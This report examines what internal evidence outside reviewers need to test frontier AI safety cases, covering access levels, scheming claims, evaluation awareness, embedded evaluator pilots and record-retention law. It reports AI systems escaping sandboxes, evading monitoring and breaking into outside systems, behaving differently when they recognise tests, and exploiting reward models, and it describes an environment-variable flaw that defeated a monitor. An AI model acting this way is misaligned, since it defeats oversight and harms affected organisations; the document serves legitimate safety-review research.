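# Reviewer access to internal evidence behind frontier AI safety arguments

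## What a safety case is and what its reviewers can see

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965, and carmakers, healthcare providers and builders of high-rises have since adopted it. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, adopted it late. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a rough safety case in 2025, it knew of no other developer that had produced one.

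Outsiders who judge an AI developer's safety case have mostly lacked the on-site access that nuclear inspectors have. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluations have tested a model through an external interface, with no view of the developer's live internal systems. Much of the evidence for the safety case is in those systems.

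### Claims, arguments and evidence

A developer might claim that its new model cannot covertly sabotage the company's work by, say, inserting a flaw into research code or spoiling a safety experiment. The claim matters because Anthropic, for one, already uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess newly trained models.

The evidence might be a set of trials in which staff told the model to plant flaws in code without being noticed, and human checkers found nearly all of them. The argument is the reasoning that connects these trials to the claim. It has to establish that the developer's elicitation was strong (that staff brought out the most the model can do), that the trial tasks resembled real work, and that the checkers were no better at finding flaws than the people who normally check code. If any of these is not true, the trials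 don't support the claim, even if their results are accurate.

Trials like these support what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an "inability" argument, which is that the model lacks the skill to do the harm. A "control" argument is that the model has the skill, but safeguards keep it from doing the harm. A "trustworthiness" argument is that the model has the skill but can be trusted not to use it.

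Real safety cases mix all of these. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) makes eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four sub-claims about earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and the company's alignment tests. Other claims are that safeguards would probably limit the damage if the models were misaligned. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low".

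A shorter list comes from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo tests models for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of unintended goals, and thinks that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

1. Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests and adversarial probing suggest that it has no propensity to do so.
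3. It never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An outsider who can only query the model can begin to test its propensities, but needs the company's records to learn what training rewarded, what happened during internal use, and whether anyone would have noticed a problem.

### How a frontier model is made, and what each step leaves behind

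Development begins with pretraining. The company trains a neural network on a very large body of text and other data. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network predicts the data well. The records from this step are the data, the code and settings, and logs of how much computing power each run used.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent. Engineers first train it on worked examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in artificial environments, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt produces a rollout, the full record of what the model wrote and did, including its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts). The company periodically saves a checkpoint,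 a copy of the model at that point in training.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also treats the decisions engineers make during training as evidence. If a model starts cheating its grader, the engineers may repair the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or they may add training data meant to overwrite the habit. The finished models could look much alike, so a reviewer would need a record of the decision to know which fix the engineers chose.

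Testing goes on throughout and produces prompts, scoring rules and transcripts, often for several variants of a model. One common variant is the helpful-only model, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Staff and automated agents then start using the model internally, often long before release. This use produces more transcripts, permission settings, monitoring alerts and incident reports than any person could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other sources. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude itself then reviewed.

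After a model is released, the developer also has usage logs, bug reports and complaints. Like any company, it also has approval emails, request tickets, board minutes and its employees' recollections.

### Kinds of access

With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this typical of most current third-party evaluations. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the chain of thought, a sample of internal logs, or the logits (the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next piece of text). White-box access lets the reviewer inspect the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes as it runs) and experiment on them. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued early on that looking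 inside a model may explain why it behaves in a certain way, while black-box tests can establish only that it does.

Internal evidence is everything beyond the model itself: training data, logs, code, documents, incident records and staff testimony. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, but the two should be kept separate because a reviewer could have full access to the weights and still not know what the company did the last time a monitor raised an alarm.

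### Who the reviewers are

A reviewer is anyone outside the developer's chain of command who tests the safety case. Non-profit evaluators have done much of this work so far. In early 2026 one of them, METR, ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust. But any of the companies could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information, and METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

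Commercial auditors play a smaller part, but a 2026 Illinois law will give them work by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Governments have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to the sabotage claim. They placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. Regulators tend to see less of the raw material. California requires developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which give much less detail than logs would.

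Official evaluators can also lack good access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, groups CAISI with Apollo and METR as evaluators that lack the time and model access to test rigorously.

### What the finished model cannot reveal

Some harm happens before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing exploited a flaw in their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. They evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught this. Anthropic's Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cases during testing.

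Some models stay inside the company, at least for a time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had built but not released a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. This gap is especially bad for the sabotage claim, because a model's best opportunities for sabotage are inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a developer unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its own research before anyone outside the company has used the model.

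Safety also depends on the systems and staff around the model. The same weights might be tolerable in a company whose monitors cover every agent and whose staff act on alerts, but dangerous in a company with neither. Reviewers cannot test these safeguards by prompting the model. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found, among other things, that changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs) caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making monitoring much less likely. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Insiders also miss flaws. ai.rud.is drew attention to an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of Anthropic's safety classifiers, which the company had not noticed at the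 time.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also be able to distinguish testing from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In the worrying case, it adapts its behaviour accordingly.

There is little doubt that models can distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to separate the two. In all six models, the probe scored an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result establishes that the information is present in the models, but not that they act on it.

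Testing whether a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested requires intervening on its reasoning or internal representations. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the chain of thought of the o3 model. Removing the reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites these figures alongside experiments in which Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in two Claude models, which increased some forms of misbehaviour.

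Other findings are less alarming. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that varied in size and even in direction between models. It also reports that Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing stated awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Nayan and colleagues that offers a plausible explanation: recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities that vary independently. If so, a reviewer cannot assume that either the o3 result or the reassuring results apply to the next model, and each model needs its own check.

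Reading the chain of thought reveals a model's awareness of being tested only if the model writes it down. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's internal probes found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. A fall in the spoken rate is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, and Forkast quoted Apollo's warning that the newer model might be less aware or might only show it less. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

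Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This remedy requires white-box access. A black-box tester who finds no sabotage in the trials cannot tell whether the model is harmless or recognised that it was being tested.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have some good reasons to refuse deeper access. Their training methods are valuable trade secrets, which Apollo's proposal for training-run assessments divides into diffuse and concentrated ones. Training data and raw chains of thought are diffuse because a competitor would need them in bulk, so the developer can protect them by having reviewers work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. An algorithmic trick is concentrated because it fits in a few sentences. Network controls can't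 protect it once a reviewer has read it, so the developer has little protection beyond a non-disclosure agreement.

Theft of the weights is a bigger fear. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards, and every remote connection to them adds another set of credentials that an attacker could steal. Outside testing can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations at two external testing partners.

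Usage logs contain what users typed, which is often private or commercially confidential, and those users never agreed to let outsiders read it. Some evidence is also hazardous in itself. A reviewer judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs a detailed account of what useful help would look like, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold such details from publication.

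Developers also fear embarrassment. A reviewer may find that a monitoring system the company praised in public does not work, and a court may then demand the reviewer's notes. A US federal court, for example, ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's forensic report on its data breach. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because the purpose of a review is to find such problems. That seems right, but a reviewer who is refused access on grounds of "security" often can't tell whether security is the real reason.

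Reviewers also have information they need to keep confidential. If a developer sees the questions in a private test set, it can train on them and ruin the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore treat confidentiality as a problem for both developers and reviewers.

The compromises so far have tended to favour the developer. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August safety case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication, but removed nothing. The reviewers could judge whether the argument held together, but had to take the underlying evidence as Anthropic described it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators,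 outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

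## Deciding what evidence each claim needs

A reviewer who wants more than the developer's own description of its evidence can decide what to request by taking one claim at a time, supposing it is false, and asking what the company's files would then contain. This is more practical than requesting everything, which rarely works because a frontier developer holds more logs than any team could read and has reasons to withhold some of them.

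A company might claim that its model cannot covertly sabotage research code. If the claim is false, the company's files may include a trial in which the checkers missed a planted flaw, a batch of trials that staff left out of the write-up, or a prompt tried late in testing that raised the model's success rate. A request for "evidence that the model is safe" will produce only the trials the company already chose to report, so reviewers need to ask for every trial, including abandoned ones, to have a chance of finding this evidence.

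### How much a result is worth

Evidence favours a claim only if that evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, take this comparison from confirmation theory. For a claim C and evidence E, it is expressed as the likelihood ratio, P(E | C) / P(E | not C). By Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get their odds after seeing the evidence.

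Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is inclined to subvert its developer, and the model then passes a test that a harmless model would always pass. If a subversive model would also pass 80% of the time, because it usually recognises the test, the reviewer's estimate should fall only to about 8%. If a subversive model would pass just 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 1%. The test transcripts could look identical in both cases, so to tell which one applies, the reviewer needs the developer's records of how hard staff tried to provoke the model and whether they checked if it recognised the test.

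Barrett and colleagues applied this reasoning to a real safety case but left the numbers out of their main text because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. They used five verbal grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two team members who did the exercise found it valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, although they could not use its outputs directly.

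### The four claims at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for "subversion", which Apollo defines as a model's attempt to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. That definition would not cover a model that lies to a customer but does not interfere with its monitors.

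The pilot covers Apollo Research's four claims, but two of them have become easier to satisfy, as the OpenAI wording quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows. Apollo had wanted strong tests to suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI's wording says that such tests "do not elicit subversion", which is a claim about test results rather than about the model. Apollo had also written that the reasoning behind subversion would be detected. It now only has to be "detectable", so there is no need to show that anyone would in fact have noticed it. Apollo's own announcement of the pilot uses the weaker wording.

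The table sets out what a reviewer would need for each claim as the pilot words it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Rollouts with the scores they earned; training environments and graders; fine-tuning data; intermediate checkpoints; records of how engineers responded to warning signs | Whether the model ever earned reward for defeating oversight, and whether engineers removed the cause or trained over the symptom |
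| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Every test, including abandoned ones, with its prompts, tools and number of attempts; the model itself, for new tests; the means to edit its reasoning or activations | Whether a clean result comes from the model's disposition, weak elicitation or recognition of the test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Transcripts of internal use; a list of which agents the company logs and which it does not; permission settings; alerts and what staff did about them | Whether nothing happened or nobody recorded it |
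| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Raw chains of thought; the monitors and their alert thresholds; the monitors' results on planted examples; records of any training that rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself | Whether an absence of alerts means an absence of subversion |

A reviewer can check part of the claim about training against the recorded score for each rollout. If a model disabled a monitor during training and the grader gave it full marks, the claim is false. But training can also create an incentive indirectly. Apollo and OpenAI have found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A model trained this way might have a reason to subvert oversight even if no rollout shows it being rewarded for doing so. To test for this indirect effect,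 a reviewer has to compare checkpoints from different stages of training. Apollo Research lists checkpoints, rollouts and reward signals among the things a training-run assessment can examine.

The claim about evaluations is the only one for which an outsider with access to the model can produce much of the evidence. The difficulty is deciding what "strong" means. A reviewer who runs a thousand new tests and finds nothing has learned little about whether the developer's own tests were strong, and perhaps not much about the model if it recognised them all as tests. Without an agreed standard, the developer can call any attempt to elicit subversion strong if it fails and unrealistic if it succeeds. The reviewer and the developer should therefore agree before testing on what would count as a strong test, such as a minimum number of attempts, the tools available to the model, and a check on what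 happens when someone suppresses its awareness of being tested.

A single transcript could refute the claim about internal use, but no practical amount of reading could confirm it. Suppose a reviewer read 10,000 transcripts drawn at random from a store as large as the 481 million that Anthropic searched, and found no attempt at subversion. The usual 95% upper bound on the rate would be about three divided by the sample size, or 3 in 10,000. The store could therefore still contain about 144,000 transcripts with an attempt, even if the reviewer misread none of the sample. Searching the whole store requires automated monitors, so the claim is only as reliable as the monitors and the logging, since monitors can't detect attempts by agents that the company never logged.

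The reviewer also has to define "internal use". The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a strict reader could say that it isn't evidence about internal use. It might count against the claim about evaluations instead, or against neither claim if the testers had not set out to elicit subversion. If the reviewer leaves such definitions until after the logs are open, the developer will know which ones favor its case.

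The last claim, on detectability, should probably be tested first. If subversive reasoning can go undetected, finding none in the internal logs or test transcripts is weak evidence that there is none. One direct check is to plant examples of subversion among ordinary transcripts and count how many the monitors catch. However, people tend to write subversive reasoning that is more explicit than a model's would be. A model that had learned to leave its plans out of its chain of thought could get past a monitor that caught every planted example.

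For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems with the behaviours they flagged, and conversations with researchers. This matches the table fairly well, but a reviewer looking for a counterexample also needs to know who selected the models and checkpoints and who decided which data and results were relevant. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, which would at least let readers tell whether it looked for subversion and found no evidence or had no opportunity to look.

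### Reviewing a safety case from the outside

Barrett and colleagues' review shows how much a team can assess with almost none of this material. They examined the safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) made an inability argument in two steps. The first is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (the ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them) to cause severe harm by scheming. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these. To support the second step, DeepMind tested models on a set of challenges, and the models passed two of the five for stealth and three of the eleven for situational awareness.

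Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the intent of the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. They praised the case for stating its argument and some of its weak points more openly than most, but they found gaps in nearly every part of it.

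The reviewers could find some of these gaps without inside information. The first step of the argument assumes that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its support for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or case study in the paper. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

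The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its argument concerns deliberate harm by a model that staff are watching. That reply is only partly convincing, because a saboteur with access to the same update system could make an attack look like a mistake.

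On the second step, the reviewers judged that the challenges moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that it lacks them in deployment. DeepMind had not shown that the model was giving its best effort. The reviewers also considered the situational awareness tests narrow and the stealth tests less independent of one another than their number suggested.

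Other gaps came from information the reviewers did not have:

- They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research.
- The paper did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own thresholds: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- They did not know whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
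- "Internal deployment" might have meant a few DeepMind teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and control of Android, Chrome and Search.
- They saw no hazard analysis, no estimate of the remaining risk and no statement of how long the conclusion would hold, although DeepMind was presumably working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.

Most of these items are facts that a developer could put in a few pages, and none are model weights or activations. Some are probably not sensitive at all. Without them, the reviewers spent part of their four person-months building their own hazard analysis and system model. They say that in a closer exchange with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing. They also recommend that a developer with evidence too sensitive to publish at least state that it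 exists and explain its role in the argument.

The review team held the document to the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. This is a fair way to find out what a deployment case would need, but it does not show how DeepMind decided.

### Grading access and confidence

Two schemes from January 2026 try to give reviewers and developers a shared scale, and they grade different things. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

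- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a wider view of risks across the company.
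- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take still fewer assumptions for granted. Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible for now, both technically and organisationally.
- AAL-4 is the level at which an auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Under this scheme, no current audit, however favorable its terms, can rule out that the developer has deceived the auditor about something important. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new reinforcement learning run or a changed monitor would be an obvious trigger for Apollo's claims to lapse.

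The other scheme grades what the reviewer receives. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for appropriate access for outside evaluators but does not define it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it, and proposes three levels. The evaluator gets black-box access and minimal information at AL1, grey-box access and substantial information at AL2, and white-box access and comprehensive information at AL3.

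A single grade is convenient for regulators but can mislead a reviewer testing a particular claim. In Charnock and colleagues' levels, model access and information increase together, but testing the claim about internal use requires a great deal of information and hardly any access to the model. A developer could reasonably refuse to share its weights and still provide everything needed to test that claim.

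### Experiments on how much access helps

The best-known experiment on access is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: getting high scores from the reward models used in training, even by exploiting errors in those models. Four teams then tried to identify the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, did not.

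This result supports deeper access, but four teams are too few to measure how much it helps. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so comparing them with the fourth cannot show which of the two made the difference. The researchers had also planted the objective through training, which left traces in the data that the teams could find. An objective that emerged by accident might leave fainter traces.

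Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure the effect of access directly. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries (data) and the number of parameters in the probe (compute). Access started with the model's output alone, then added its raw scores, then its hidden layers one at a time from the output inward. For each combination of resources, they kept the best score from a range of probe designs. They then drew level curves through the combinations that performed equally well. Where a curve connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

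| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute, more than access |
| Detect a developer that reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access above all, especially to early hidden layers |
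| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | The first hidden layer made available; data and compute helped modestly |

In the lie-detection task, deeper access did not always improve the probes' performance when they were tested on kinds of lie absent from their training, while more compute continued to help. A reviewer looking for subversion usually has the same problem, because nobody knows in advance what form it will take. Goyal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which white-box deception detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones, and a benchmark on which existing detectors systematically failed to detect some types of lie.

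These findings apply only partly to a safety case. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, and those in the fairness task had just five input features. The probes learned from examples in which someone had already labelled the lies or manipulations, but a reviewer at OpenAI has no such labels. The scores are also lower bounds, because a better method might get more out of the same resources. The most important limitation here is that Goyal and colleagues did not test documents or logs, though they name both as possible extensions. Their exchange rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many extra queries would make up for a missing incident report, and for the claim about internal use, probably no number would.

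### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is an objection to the whole idea of giving reviewers access. An evaluator may have a desk at the developer's office, a staff login and four months, and still find nothing that bears on whether a claim is true. The lie-detection result is a small example, since giving the probes extra layers to look at did not always make them more accurate. Access may also give the public false comfort, because readers may be reassured by a developer's announcement that outsiders have had deep access before those outsiders have found anything.

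A review is best designed around specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's claims. Each request for access then has a stated purpose, and the developer can refuse requests that bear on none of the claims. For each claim, a reader of the final report can ask what the evaluators looked for, whether they would have found it if it existed, and what they did find.

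This answers the objection, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the claims. A developer can choose claims it already knows it can support, or word them to exclude awkward cases. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation after the Hugging Face break-in was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and that the three investigators could not query the main model involved. A review limited to such a list might answer every question correctly and still miss the most important fact. The reviewer needs some freedom to add claims and follow unexpected evidence. OpenAI's plan for METR, another of its four assessors, partly provides this freedom. METR would set its own priorities and revise its searches as it went, within one selected training run and the agreed access.

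## Making sure the records exist

Reviewers who are free to follow unexpected evidence still can't examine what the company deleted months ago or never wrote down. Logging systems commonly erase old entries on a schedule, engineers delete checkpoints to free up storage, and people settle many decisions in meetings without minutes. A developer can therefore lose the material behind a safety claim without trying to hide anything. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, the relevant information may be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, so record-keeping has to start earlier.

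### The records a reviewer needs

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model lineage: which checkpoint each tested, internal and released version came from | Did the company test the model it is now using? |
| Versions of the training data, environments and graders | What did the model learn from, and what behaviour could have earned it a reward? |
| Reward changes, with dates and reasons | How did engineers respond when the model cheated? |
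| Evaluation settings and full transcripts | How hard did staff try to bring out the ability, and why did the model fail? |
| Monitoring alerts with their outcomes | Did anyone act on the warnings? |
| Incident tickets | What went wrong, when did staff find out, and what did they change? |
| Decision memos | What did the people who approved the model know, and which objections did they overrule? |

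All of these records need dates and version numbers. A log of reward changes is much less useful if nobody can tell whether a change came before or after the test it might have affected.

### A March claim reviewed in November

Suppose that in March a developer claims its new model cannot break into a company network on its own. The model solved 6 of 60 test tasks, and the developer's threshold for adding stronger safeguards was 12. An outside reviewer starts checking the claim in November, and any of the following steps could fail because a record is missing.

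1. The reviewer looks for the model. The company has updated it several times under the same product name, so without the lineage record and the March checkpoint, only the current version is available. If that version solves 20 tasks, the claim may still have been true in March.
2. The reviewer repeats the test. This requires the original prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts per task. Without them, a new score of 14 could mean that the developer's elicitation was weak or that the reviewer allowed more attempts.
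3. The reviewer reads the 54 failures to see whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or ran out of time. Suppose a faulty test environment cut 12 of them short. The true score could then be anywhere from 6 to 18, and the result no longer supports the claim. If the company kept only five transcripts, drawn at random from the 60, there is a 31% chance that none of them shows the fault.
4. The reviewer asks about other attempts. Staff may have tried a different set of tools, scored 14, and dropped the run because they thought it was buggy. Only a log of every run, including abandoned ones, would reveal this.
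5. The reviewer checks the threshold. If the company raised it from 5 to 12 after seeing early results, the claim looks much weaker. A dated decision memo would settle the matter, but people's memories eight months later probably wouldn't.
6. The reviewer asks whether the claim still holds. Engineers may have added training on network administration in May, and a monitor may have flagged a successful intrusion in July. If the company kept no record of the training change and deleted the alert after 90 days, the reviewer has no way to tell when the claim lapsed.

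*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, the company would have released two more models in the eight months before the reviewer arrived.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, as Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* explains. Developers may sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to have the documentation ready when they put a model on the market, either on the Code's own form or in another format that covers the same information. Freshfields lists the form's headings, which include the training process, the data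 used for training and testing, computing resources and energy use. The completed form describes how the company made the model, but a reviewer could not use it to reconstruct a training run.

The safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, goes further. The developer must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report containing all relevant evaluation results, an account of how staff elicited the model's abilities, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any other samples that materially inform the understanding of a risk. The developer must provide more samples if the AI Office later asks. It can meet such a request only if it has kept the transcripts, but the chapter sets no period for keeping them.

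American state laws require less. The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closest to what a reviewer needs because it required developers to document and retain detailed test results, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The transparency and reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer include the duty to document and retain test results, but they require a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the redacted information for five years. California's SB 53 has the same five-year rule, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' required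 frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

Illinois has the same five-year rule and also requires developers to keep the report of each annual outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work but lets the developer forbid them to copy, retain or remove anything. The developer may therefore hold the only copy of the evidence behind the audit and has no express duty to keep it.

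| Law or code | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the model documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Detailed descriptions of the architecture, the model's place in larger systems, evaluations and safety mitigations | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
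| EU Code, safety chapter | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or its documentation, whichever is later |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Key decisions and processes in risk assessment | No stated period |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years |
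| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit reports | As long as a frontier model is in deployment, plus 5 years |

### What a developer could still delete

None of these rules expressly requires a developer to keep full transcripts. The EU chapter comes closest, but a detailed description of an evaluation would not reveal the faulty environment in the March example unless staff had already noticed the fault.

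Records of abandoned tests and training runs are also easy to lose. The EU chapter requires all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so the developer must judge whether a test that staff dropped as buggy was relevant. The ten-year periods start when a model goes on the market, which may never happen after an abandoned training run, so it is unclear how long they protect records of a model that stays inside the company.

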